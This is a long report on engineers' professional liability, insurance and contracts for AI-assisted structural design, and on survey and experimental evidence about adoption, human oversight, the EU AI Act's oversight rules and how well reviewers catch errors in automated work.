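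Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. AI Home Building's *AI design liability insurance gap*, an anonymous web article, describes two standard forms from the insurance data company Verisk, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, that took effect in January 2026. The article gives a hypothetical example in which an architect accepts an undersized timber beam from an AI tool and the architect's errors-and-omissions insurer refuses to pay $87,000 for the repair. These forms would not justify that refusal, because they amend commercial general liability policies, which cover such things as a visitor's fall in the office. Those policies commonly exclude a design firm's professional services already, and adding a CG form to one does not change the firm's separate errors-and-omissions policy.

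Some insurance exclusions could leave a firm without cover when an AI-assisted design fails. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions. An engineer can only find out whether a similar exclusion applies by reading the endorsements in the firm's policy at each renewal.

Even without an exclusion, a firm's use of AI may affect its premium or whether it can get cover. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports that AI is changing how professional indemnity insurers judge the risk of insuring architects. Lucas (2026) takes a more relaxed view in the trade article *AI won't sink A&E firms. Poor governance will*, arguing that the seal keeps a person accountable for each design decision and that firms with good internal rules can turn AI into a competitive advantage. This view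 seems right for negligence claims, because an insurer that already covers an engineer's failure to check a junior's drawing takes on a similar risk when software makes the drawing. The comparison weakens if many firms use the same tool, because one flaw could then produce claims from all of them in the same year.

### What the contract can change

The engineer's contract with the owner can shift the loss to either of them. In a Washington case described in Miller Nash's *Washington Supreme Court announces the death of contracts*, a developer hired the engineering firm D.R. Strong for an estimated $33,150 and agreed to limit the firm's liability to the fees paid. The developer declined the firm's offer to remove the limit for another $1,650, then later sued for more than $1.5 million. The state's supreme court let the negligence claims go forward despite the limit, so such a clause may not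 fully protect an engineer.

An owner can also ask for more than reasonable care. Walijarvi's letter about the basement was not a binding guarantee, partly because his contract allowed amendments only in a document both sides had signed. A signed clause promising that all AI-generated work will be free of errors might well be binding. That would be dangerous for the engineer, because professional liability policies generally cover negligence and exclude additional promises. The firm would have to pay, without insurance, for a mistake that no reasonable engineer would have caught.

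Owners who worry about AI have more sensible options, such as requiring the engineer to ask before using it, forbidding uploads of site data to outside services, or asking for a record of the tool's outputs and the checks on them. Engineers can meet these requirements. A breach that caused a loss could still lead to a claim, and the records would make it much easier to establish what the engineer checked.

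An engineer can breach a design contract over copyright even if the structure is sound. SGH notes that many design contracts transfer copyright in the documents to the owner once the owner has paid, while in the United States purely AI-generated work has no copyright. An engineer who agreed to such a transfer might be unable to make it if the drawing set came almost entirely from a model.

### Illustration: a $2 million repair

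The figures are invented, but the arrangement resembles Mortenson's. An engineering firm pays $12,000 a year for an AI design tool, under a licence that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The tool undersizes a connection, and the engineer of record seals the drawings without finding the error. Nobody is hurt, but the town has to spend $2 million on repairs.

If the engineer was negligent, the firm owes the town $2 million and can recover at most $12,000, or 0.6%, from the vendor. The engineer, the firm or their insurer pays the rest, at least $1,988,000.

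The table shows who would bear the $2 million under different assumptions. The insured firm has a policy that pays up to $1 million after a $50,000 deductible, and legal costs are left out. The firm with a contractual limit has agreed with the town to pay no more than its $100,000 fee, and the limit holds.

| Situation | Vendor | Firm or engineer | Insurer | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent, no insurance | $12,000 | $1,988,000 | $0 | $0 |
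| Negligent, insured | $12,000 | $988,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Negligent, no insurance, liability limited to the fee | $12,000 | $88,000 | $0 | $1,900,000 |
| Not negligent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The town bears the whole loss in the last case because the engineer took reasonable care and the town has no contract with the vendor. The European directive would not change the result in any of these rows, since the only claimants are a town and a firm. The directive would matter if the connection had failed under a pedestrian, who could claim from the vendor regardless of the $12,000 limit.

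## How duty and liability shape engineers' acceptance of AI tools

An engineering firm that could lose most of $2 million over one undersized connection has reason to be wary of the AI tool that proposed it. Firms are still adopting such tools, partly because accepting AI can mean three things. Engineers may try a tool on an old project. They may use it for early concepts, such as comparing a truss with girders for the town's footbridge. Or they may rely on it in sealed work, for instance by putting the girder size it proposed on the drawing. If liability affects acceptance, it should do so mainly in sealed work, because a wrong girder size can injure people, ruin the firm and end the engineer's career, while a poor concept normally wastes only a few hours.

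### How many engineers use AI

Estimates of AI use from 2025 and 2026 range from 27% to 86%, mostly because the surveys asked different people about different things. Building Design+Construction's *U.S. leads the world in AI for the built environment* (2025) covers a survey by the engineering firm Arup, and ASCE (2025) covers one by Bluebeam, which sells software to the construction industry. *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, by the lawyers Croft and Benz (2026), summarises a survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA). Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) has the highest figure, and Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) gives more detail on the same survey.

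| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebeam, 2025 | 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals worldwide | AI in their operations | 27% |
| Arup, 2025 | Over 5,000 architects, engineers and city planners in ten countries | AI tools every day | 36% |
| Arup, 2025 | The same people | AI tools at least every few days | 67% |
| RIBA, 2026 | Architecture practices | AI at least occasionally | 74% |
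| Omni Calculator, 2026 | Over 400 engineering professionals and students in the United States | Any use of AI | 86% |

Accounts of the same survey can differ in wording. Croft and Benz report RIBA's 74% as practices that use AI at least occasionally, but CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) describes the same 74% as using it "for most projects". "At least occasionally" is more likely to be right, since Croft and Benz give a consistent series for that measure going back to 2024. Questions about particular tasks produce lower figures. *AI in Commercial Property and Construction Report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) puts regular use in specific construction processes at 19%, up from 12% a year earlier.

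It probably also matters whether respondents answer for themselves or for their firm. In late 2025, most American engineering firms were only piloting AI or using it in a limited way, according to ACEC Research Institute's *Engineering Business Sentiment 2025 Q4* (2025). A junior engineer at one of those firms could still truthfully tell Omni Calculator that they use AI.

RIBA's survey results come closest to separating early concepts from technical work. Of the practices that use AI, 56% use it for early visualisation, 40% to check designs against standards and regulations, and 24% to write specifications or do technical design. The last group is only about 18% of all the practices that responded. The respondents were architects, and the survey was an open invitation, so AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. In *A Transformative Era*, from the National Council of Structural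 Engineers Associations (NCSEA), almost 30% of structural engineers reported using AI weekly or daily. It gives neither a date nor the number of respondents, so the figure is hard to compare with Arup's.

Far fewer engineers trust AI tools than use them. In Omni Calculator's survey of engineers, 89% said they verify every result, 5% did not trust the output at all and 6% trusted it without hesitation. About half (52%) do a quick manual calculation, which would catch a gross error but probably not a slightly weak girder, and 29% consult textbooks or manuals. These answers are self-reported, and the company publishes online calculators, so it has some interest in showing that engineers still calculate.

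None of these figures shows how many engineers rely on AI in work they seal, or whether liability is why the others don't. The interview studies offer better evidence of the reasons, but they also have limitations.

### A street design tool and a chatbot

In *StreetDesignAI*, Wang, Nader and colleagues (2026) built a program for designing cycle lanes and tested whether people would want to use it at work. The designer picks a real street, and the program retrieves a photograph and map data. A language model then rates the street for safety and comfort as four kinds of cyclist might, from fearless daily riders to people who would never cycle, and lists advantages and drawbacks for drivers. The designer can change the lane's width, paint or barriers, then see an altered photograph and new ratings. To make the simulated cyclists more realistic, Wang and colleagues trained the model on about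 12,400 street assessments by 427 real cyclists.

In the test, 26 people redesigned one street with StreetDesignAI and another with ChatGPT. The order and the pairing of street and tool varied between participants. Afterwards they rated both tools on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | ChatGPT | StreetDesignAI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use it in professional work | 2.88 | 3.62 | 0.025 |
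| Overall satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.85 | 0.034 |
| Help with understanding new perspectives | 3.46 | 4.04 | 0.031 |
| Authenticity of the cyclists' feedback | 3.31 | 3.77 | 0.070 |
| Ease of use | 3.88 | 4.19 | 0.185 |

Average intention to use rose from just below the neutral midpoint of 3 to somewhat above it. The p-value means that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in forty if people had no real preference. This is only moderate evidence, particularly because the paper makes six such comparisons. Twelve of the 26 participants had also given the interviews that shaped the program, which may have led them to rate it more favorably.

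The study's remarks about responsibility come from interviews after the test. A 27-year-old doctoral student who had worked on one to three projects said that "public safety and professional liability require human oversight". The same student said that engineers sign and seal the drawings and "that responsibility can't be handed off to an AI system". Participants did not need a licence, and Wang and colleagues count 14 of the 26 as practising professionals. Going by their list of participants, the 14 must include a 19-year-old environmental fellow with less than a year's experience.

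The practitioners talked more about where the tool would fit into their work. A traffic engineer valued it for exploring alternatives "before committing resources to detailed analysis". A transportation engineer estimated that the tool would cut an assessment from three or four hours to 30 minutes, but thought only a person could really understand a particular site. An entry-level engineer pointed out that designers would still have to talk to residents and check the design standards.

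Participants also tolerated errors. An urban planner said that the program sometimes reported cycling infrastructure that wasn't there, but called its image generation incredibly valuable for developing concepts. A nonexistent cycle lane is a nuisance in a concept sketch but would be a serious defect in a sealed plan. The planner's tolerance fits the idea that engineers' acceptance depends on what they will have to answer for. It does not establish that idea, because no participant had to seal anything and their liability did not vary.

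Wang and colleagues measured participants' confidence but not the quality of their designs. Average confidence in turning cyclists' needs into design decisions rose from 3.27 before the test to 4.19 after participants used StreetDesignAI. The program's own ratings give some reason to doubt that the streets improved as much. For the simulated cyclists most afraid of traffic, the redesigned streets averaged 3.67 out of 10 for safety, slightly below the 3.74 for existing streets. Those ratings may also be wrong, since nobody compared them with real cyclists' views of the same streets. Still, greater confidence without a better design would not justify an engineer's reliance on the tool in sealed work.

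### Six groups that agree

ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on a literature review and 21 interviews with people from six groups: engineering firms, public owners of infrastructure, technology vendors, AI consultants, insurance and legal professionals, and licensing authorities. All six groups held that engineers remain responsible for the quality of what they deliver, whatever tools they use. The lawyers and insurers added that a wrong output creates liability only when an engineer relies on it without proper review. The licensing officials held that responsible charge requires meaningful involvement throughout the work, not only a final review, a position close to NSPE's.

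The public owners were relaxed about engineers using AI. One did not mind whether an engineer used it, saying, "I care whether the answer is right." They expected the same accuracy and accountability as before, and said they were buying expertise rather than hours. However, a couple of interviewees reported that some owners have begun adding contract clauses on AI, including rules on disclosure and approval. Some clients evidently care how the engineer gets the answer, at least on sensitive projects.

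It is hard to know how much weight to give the agreement. The Institute chose its 21 people for their experience and the variety of their roles, which is a sensible way to find out what informed people worry about but not how many share each worry. Even unanimous agreement among 21 randomly chosen engineers would be compatible with about 13% of the profession disagreeing. The report warns readers not to treat the convergence as a statistical measure of agreement across the industry, though its conclusion refers to "a broad consensus emerging across the engineering ecosystem". It seldom gives numbers, using "several participants" instead. The Institute had also drawn up its framework of eight risk headings, including professional liability, before the interviews, so some of the common themes may have come from the framework.

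The six groups are also less independent than they look. Owners benefit from having an insured engineer to claim against. Vendors whose licences require users to verify everything have a strong reason to agree that the engineer is responsible. Licensing authorities keep their jurisdiction, and engineering firms keep a service that clients cannot buy elsewhere. They may all be right, but each group would have a reason to hold the engineer responsible even if human review caught very few errors.

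Azie and Meng (2025), in *The Ethical Compass of the Machine*, interviewed 12 people about using language models for ethical decisions in construction projects. The sample was five project managers, three AI developers, two compliance officers and two ethics consultants. Eleven talked about trust in AI, ten about bias or fairness, nine about accountability and eight about regulation or law. One compliance officer said, "The moment something goes wrong, the question will be 'who is accountable?'" All 12 insisted on human oversight.

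The questions made that unanimity likely. Interviewers asked whether current AI systems can "fully replace human decision-making in ethically sensitive construction tasks", and few people with a career in construction would say yes. Asking whether a manager must approve every output, or only some kinds, would have revealed more. The reporting is also careless in places. For example, the paper quotes an engineer, although its description of the sample includes none. The paper adds some evidence that people in construction connect oversight with accountability, but it provides little evidence on whether licensed engineers would use AI in sealed designs.

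### Safety, liability and self-interest

Engineers usually cite public safety when they insist on human responsibility. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, argued to ASCE that this concern applies even to accurate AI, because if a model becomes right 98% of the time, the remaining 2% of errors only get harder to find. The worry is reasonable, although a reviewer who misses those errors does little to protect the public. Accuracy was also the most common concern in Omni Calculator's survey, at 85%, ahead of ethical or safety risks at 53%. But an engineer who worries about accuracy might be thinking of public safety, a lawsuit or the firm's reputation.

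Fear of personal liability would produce much the same statements. The doctoral student in the StreetDesignAI study mentioned public safety and professional liability in a single sentence, and the two are hard to separate because the law holds engineers liable for carelessness so that they will protect the public. But fear of liability should lead engineers to do some things that concern for safety would not, such as avoiding a tool that reduces errors because its use would be hard to defend in court. Architects told RIBA they were unsure whether their insurance would cover AI errors, which is a worry about liability regardless of the effect on safety.

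Liability can encourage engineers to use AI as well as discourage them. HCR Law reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, told negligence lawyers in 2024 that professionals would be "damned if they do and damned if they don't" use AI. An engineer worried only about being sued would adopt an AI check once most competent firms had done so, even without believing that it made bridges safer.

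One explanation for engineers' reluctance to accept AI tools is that they are protecting their status and fees, and there is decent evidence that both are under threat. NCSEA's *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce and Teams* calls "value perception" the profession's central vulnerability, because clients have long misunderstood what structural engineers do and AI makes the work look quicker. Alastair MacGregor of WSP complained to ASCE that when earlier software made engineers faster, clients paid less. Niknaz Aftahi thought two or three architects would probably replace ten. In RIBA's survey, 59% of practices thought AI would reduce staff across the profession, and 55% thought it would let people without sufficient qualifications design buildings.

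Professional bodies have used the argument for oversight to ask for a larger role. NSPE urged the United States Office of Management and Budget to have third parties verify AI systems, with a professional engineer in responsible charge. In comments to another federal agency, NSPE asked for licensed engineers or "duly certified individuals" with authority to approve or reject AI projects. The second request is easier to defend because it would also let people with other qualifications do this work. A licence to design bridges is little evidence that someone can test an AI system for hospitals. RIBA likewise linked its survey results to its campaign for regulating competence, and CIAT's invitation to the survey, *RIBA AI Survey 2026* (2026), listed support for "policy and advocacy work" as one of its purposes.

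Some evidence is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Only about 8% of the people in Arup's 2025 survey saw AI as a risk to their own job, although the survey predates models that could draw a permit set, and people may be more optimistic about their own job than about their profession. In *Engineering Firms Report Rebounding Economic Confidence, Accelerating AI Investment*, Jain (2026) describes a "decisive strategic shift" towards AI in a survey of 628 engineering firm executives. A profession intent only on protecting its working hours would presumably be less keen to adopt AI.

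A firm's financial motive for requiring human review depends on how the client pays. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, 700 of them for documentation, the share Aftahi gives for architects, and AI halves the documentation time. A firm that charges by the hour now bills 650 hours. If someone must also spend 100 hours reviewing the AI's drawings, it bills 750, so a rule requiring human review increases its revenue. With a fixed fee, the same 100 hours add to the firm's costs, so it gains financially by reviewing less. Self-interest can therefore explain a fixed-fee firm's insistence on thorough review only if the firm expects the review to protect it from claims or win it clients.

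Engineers' self-interest does not make them wrong when they say they are indispensable, since whether review prevents collapses does not depend on who gets paid for it. Their self-interest does justify giving less weight to such statements, however many groups agree, and more weight to measurements of what reviewers catch.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from more interviews. They could offer engineers an AI-designed part with a known error rate, ask how much review it needs before use, and change one condition at a time.

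| Condition that changes | Motive that predicts a large effect |
|---|---|
| A failure would dent a handrail instead of dropping the deck, with the same penalty for the engineer | Public safety |
| The owner covers all claims and the licensing board rules out discipline | Personal liability |
| An equally accurate checker without a licence does the review | Status and fees |
| The client pays a fixed fee instead of an hourly rate | Status and fees |

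The comparison with an unlicensed checker would be the most interesting, because concerns about safety and status predict opposite answers. An engineer concerned only with safety should accept the unlicensed checker if it is equally accurate. Participants might doubt that the accuracy is the same, so the researchers would have to show them the test results.

People also tend to describe themselves as more public-spirited than they are, so records of behaviour would be better still. For example, if an insurer adds an AI exclusion to some firms' policies, researchers could compare the hours those firms and similar ones spend on review before and after the change. The exclusion doesn't make the bridges more dangerous, so if the affected firms began to spend much more time on review or use AI less, that would suggest they were responding to liability.

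On present evidence, safety and liability together probably explain most of an individual engineer's caution about sealed work, but nobody appears to have published a study of engineers that shows how much each contributes. Status and fees seem more useful for explaining what professional bodies lobby for.

### The uses that liability leaves open

Firms tend to start with AI in work that engineers do not seal. In *Towards AI Adoption in the Structural Engineering Profession*, Sundal, Martin and colleagues (2025) list pilot projects from their own firms, including searching old project files, taking meeting notes, tracking clients, estimating quantities early in a design and finding conflicts between drawings and specifications. In one example closer to sealed calculations, engineers use AI to write a script that reads steel joist dimensions from a fabricator's drawings and enters them in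 analysis software. An engineer can check the dimensions against the drawings, and conventional software still does the structural analysis.

Liability and convenience both help explain this pattern. The NCSEA Foundation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Program* notes that some of the most accessible AI tools are for communication, organisation and managing tasks. A firm might begin with meeting notes simply because the tool costs $30 a month and works, while reliable tools for designing connections have been harder to find.

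Liability should affect how engineers use AI in technical work more than whether they use it. For example, using AI to check the footbridge drawings against the building code adds little legal risk if engineers also do the usual manual check, but considerable risk if the AI check replaces it. In RIBA's survey, 40% of the practices that use AI use it to check compliance, but they could be doing so alongside manual checks or instead of them.

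The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists building finite element models and helping to design structural elements among its examples of AI use. An engineer can let a tool propose a girder and then calculate its strength independently. If the calculation is sound, the firm is no more exposed to liability than if a junior engineer had proposed the girder. Liability most discourages engineers from relying on outputs they have no practical way to verify, such as a connection whose behaviour only a specialist could model. It also discourages them from uploading a client's confidential data to a public chatbot, however good the answer might be.

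Even uses of AI that look harmless can carry risk. An engineer may be negligent if they report an old bridge as sound because software missed a crack in a photograph, even though the software produced no design. If an automatic meeting summary leaves out the town's remark that a maintenance truck will cross a footbridge, the designer may check the girder for the wrong load.

Fear of liability may also lead some engineers to hide their use of AI instead of avoiding it. Several of the ACEC Research Institute's interviewees thought firms underestimate how much their employees already use public AI tools without permission. Only 19% of practices in RIBA's survey had a written AI policy, and about 26% of NCSEA's respondents said their organisation had a formal one. Employees who expect the firm's lawyers to object to a tool that saves them hours have a reason not to mention it. If a junior engineer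 then drafts the footbridge's connection details with an unapproved chatbot, the engineer of record may seal them after checking them only as closely as a careful junior's own work.

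## How well people catch errors in automated design work

The fourth premise in the argument for human responsibility is that ordinary checks catch errors in automated design work. An engineer of record who seals connection details without knowing that a chatbot drafted them relies on such a check to catch the chatbot's errors. Researchers can test this premise more directly than the premises about who should answer for a design, by giving reviewers work that contains known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

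### Oversight and approval

Human oversight includes being able to question and change a tool's output before approving it. An engineer who seals a 60-sheet drawing set after only scrolling through it has not overseen the work.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the task. An engineer reviewing the design of a town footbridge, for example, needs the authority to reject a truss and access to the soil report and calculations. The engineer must also not be too tired or rushed to use them, and must care more about finding errors than about meeting the deadline. Someone who approves designs without checking them may meet only the first condition.

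The most useful measure of a review is its detection rate, the share of the errors in the work that the reviewer finds. A firm can't calculate this rate from its ordinary records. If an engineer rejects 5 of 100 connections that an AI tool drafted, the firm can't tell whether the tool made 5 errors or 50.

### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The company that supplies such a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

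1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Most of this list would suit a design tool, although a stop button matters little when nothing happens until a contractor builds from the drawing. The law sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

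The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is the most unusual, because lawmakers rarely write a psychological bias into a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers have to enable this awareness. This requirement is fairly weak, since a person can know about automation bias and still have it.

### Whether the Act covers design tools

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and software that designs a footbridge is almost certainly not one. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

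One is the list of uses in the Act's Annex III, which for infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that a member state must also have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same system could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

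The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of AI systems that are and are not high-risk, all for infrastructure in operation rather than design. A system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges and a translation tool that helps a traffic control centre talk to drivers are both high-risk. A system that predicts maintenance needs as one safety measure among several is not.

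Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, reaches the same conclusion about design and inspection, and finds it counterintuitive that the Act leaves out software that rates the condition of a bridge. She also writes that bridges are not on the list, which is too broad given the Commission's example about heavy objects. But her main point holds, because a translation tool can be high-risk under the Act while a program that sizes girders is not.

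An AI system can also qualify through products covered by certain European safety laws, such as lifts, cableways and pressure equipment. According to the European Commission, the system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment. An AI system that controls a lift's brakes might qualify, but a language model that drew the lift shaft would not, because it is not part of the lift.

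According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human review, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. Human review can help only to show that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the same regulation, a firm that uses any AI system professionally in the EU, including a design tool, must still take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

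Article 14 is mainly useful to engineers as a description of the abilities an overseer needs. It does not indicate how many errors a person with all five would catch.

### People checking people

In *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems bei Bauwerken* (1976), Matousek and Schneider analysed 800 structural failures. Where engineers were at fault, the most common cause was insufficient knowledge, at 36%. Relying on other people without enough control accounted for another 9%.

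They also considered whether anyone could have found the errors in time. They judged that the next person in the process would have noticed the error by taking ordinary care in about 32% of cases, and that finding it would have taken additional checks in another 55%. Only about 13% would probably have escaped both. These figures suggest that checking could catch most such errors, but in practice it had not stopped any of these from reaching a real structure.

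These figures are not detection rates, however. Matousek and Schneider knew where the error was when they judged whether someone could have found it, which makes almost any error look easy to find. Their sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out errors that checkers caught before construction and cannot be used to calculate what share of all errors they caught.

In *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989), Stewart and Melchers modelled three types of check: a designer's check of their own work, a detailed check by someone else, and a quick overview by an experienced engineer. Designers checking their own work tend to find slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, but miss their own misunderstandings because they repeat them. Whether an overview catches an error depends on how wrong the result looks. An experienced engineer would notice a footbridge girder of half the usual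 depth, but probably not one that is 15% too weak. A detailed check finds more errors when the checker has more time. Design review therefore has no single detection rate, and the rate for one type of check is little guide to the rate for another.

Checks matter even without AI because people make mistakes at a steady rate. In exercises Melchers ran in the 1980s, participants made mistakes in roughly 1 to 3% of simple steps, such as reading a value from a table or doing a short calculation. Even at 1% per step, a 50-step calculation has a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39).

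The best older evidence on what share of known errors people catch comes from spreadsheets, which engineers use for many calculations. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted errors in a spreadsheet and had students inspect it. Students working alone found 63% of the errors. Licensed engineers might do better with calculations in their own field. But the students had been told to look for errors, whereas an engineer checking a good colleague's neat drawings may half expect to find none.

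### How Sleipner A sank

People can also miss an error because it comes from software they trust. Sleipner A was a gas platform for the Norwegian North Sea, with a hollow concrete base of 24 cells. On 23 August 1991, a cell wall failed while the contractor was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger as a test. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke apart on the seabed. Everyone on board escaped, but the loss was about $700 million.

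Wherever three of the round cells met, they left a small triangular gap that was open to the sea. As the base went deeper, the water in these gaps pressed harder on the surrounding walls. The designers calculated the forces with NASTRAN, a well-established finite element program, but they divided the structure into pieces that were too coarse and distorted near the gaps. As a result, the analysis underestimated the shear force, which tends to slice through a wall next to its supports, by 47%, and the designers made the walls too weak. Poorly anchored reinforcement weakened them further. The project's quality assurance did not catch the error. After the accident, a more careful analysis predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65 metres.

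A short hand calculation would have exposed the mistake. Suppose a horizontal strip of wall spans a distance L between two supports, and water pushes on each metre of it with a force p. The supports together carry the full force, pL, so each end of the strip carries about pL/2. A reviewer who compared this with the printout would have seen that the printed figure was little more than half as large. In *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins and colleagues (1997) concluded that simple hand calculations can supply most of the important design figures even for a complex structure, and that engineers should always do them.

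The sinking of the platform shows that a competent team can accept a wrong answer from a respected program even when a few lines of arithmetic would give the right one. A single case does not establish how often reviewers miss such errors.

### Experiments with known errors

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which licensed engineers review AI-generated structural designs with planted errors. The closest evidence comes from software engineering. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed programs with known problems, sometimes starting from a language model's review. When they had the model's review, they accepted most of its comments as valid and tended to concentrate on the parts of the program itrefered to. They found more minor problems than reviewers who worked unaided, but did not find a greater number of serious ones or save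 time.

This result is worrying for anyone who plans to give reviewers a drawing set marked up by AI. If the model circles a wrong bolt grade on sheet 12, the engineer may check that sheet closely and skim the one with the undersized girder. But the sample was small, at 29 people, and a program differs from a bridge in many ways, including that a programmer can run it.

A larger study, *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026), analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported stepping in 172 times. In 74.4% of these cases they thought the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too generic, and they identified an outright error in only 16.9%. They mostly responded by editing the output themselves or rewording the request.

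Judging whether a design suits its purpose is part of engineering. A truss can satisfy every equation and still be wrong for a park where flood debris collects. But the journals cannot show how many errors the students missed, because students had to describe an intervention only if they had marked the output as flawed. They were also more confident in their assessment when they rated an output perfect than when they saw minor flaws. If some of the outputs they rated perfect contained errors, the students were more confident when they missed those errors than when they noticed minor flaws.

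Medicine has better experiments, because researchers can write a case with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received deliberately wrong advice in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The drop was probably larger on the three cases with wrong advice, since the average also includes three cases where the advice was sound.

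All these physicians had received 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This makes it doubtful that the awareness Article 14 calls for is enough. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it does not show that AI made the physicians perform worse than they would have alone.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) measured how often a wrong AI suggestion changes a correct answer. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a good estimate of their own with a bad one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong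 advice when they did follow it.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at all experience levels classified about 80% of scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, and even the most experienced got fewer than half right, about 45%. Senior engineers may similarly be better than juniors at resisting a bad girder size suggested by AI.

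The radiologists did much worse than the pathologists. One likely reason is that the pathologists committed to their own estimates before seeing the machine's, while the radiologists saw its suggestion together with the scan. The tasks and scoring also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether people and AI do better together

For a while, the standard reference on this question was *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but fairly clear 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations tended to fall short of the better of the two when the AI was better alone, and to exceed it when the people were.

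The experiments in that analysis mostly predate capable language models, and many used simple classifiers. Later research has paid more attention to how people and AI share the task. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Some gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. In both groups, the AI then summarized where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant.

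A person with a good model can clearly do better than the person alone, which is a reason to give engineers the tools. It is weaker support for premise 4, which is about what the person adds to the model. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that the person adds less as the model improves, and may eventually make the results worse.

### Fewer errors, weaker review

Suppose an AI tool gets a share e of its connections wrong, and the engineer who reviews them catches a share d of the errors. The share that is still wrong after review is

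r = e(1 − d)

The table uses invented figures to compare an early tool with a better one. The better tool makes so few mistakes that its reviewer has become less attentive and catches only half as large a share of them.

| | Early tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Connections wrong before review | 10% | 1% |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Connections wrong after review | 2% | 0.6% |
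| Errors left among 1,000 connections | 20 | 6 |
| Connections reviewed for each error caught | 12.5 | 250 |

The designs have become safer even though the review has become much weaker. With the better tool and no review at all, only 1% of connections would be wrong, half as many as with the early tool and a diligent reviewer. Someone who looked only at detection rates would conclude that oversight is failing, while someone who looked only at the finished designs would see no problem.

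Reviewers plausibly become less effective as errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Dan Reynolds of Walter P Moore worries that a model's last 2% of errors are the hardest to find, and this result supports that concern. In the table, the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 40%, a steeper fall than Wolfe and colleagues measured, and the better tool still gives the better result.

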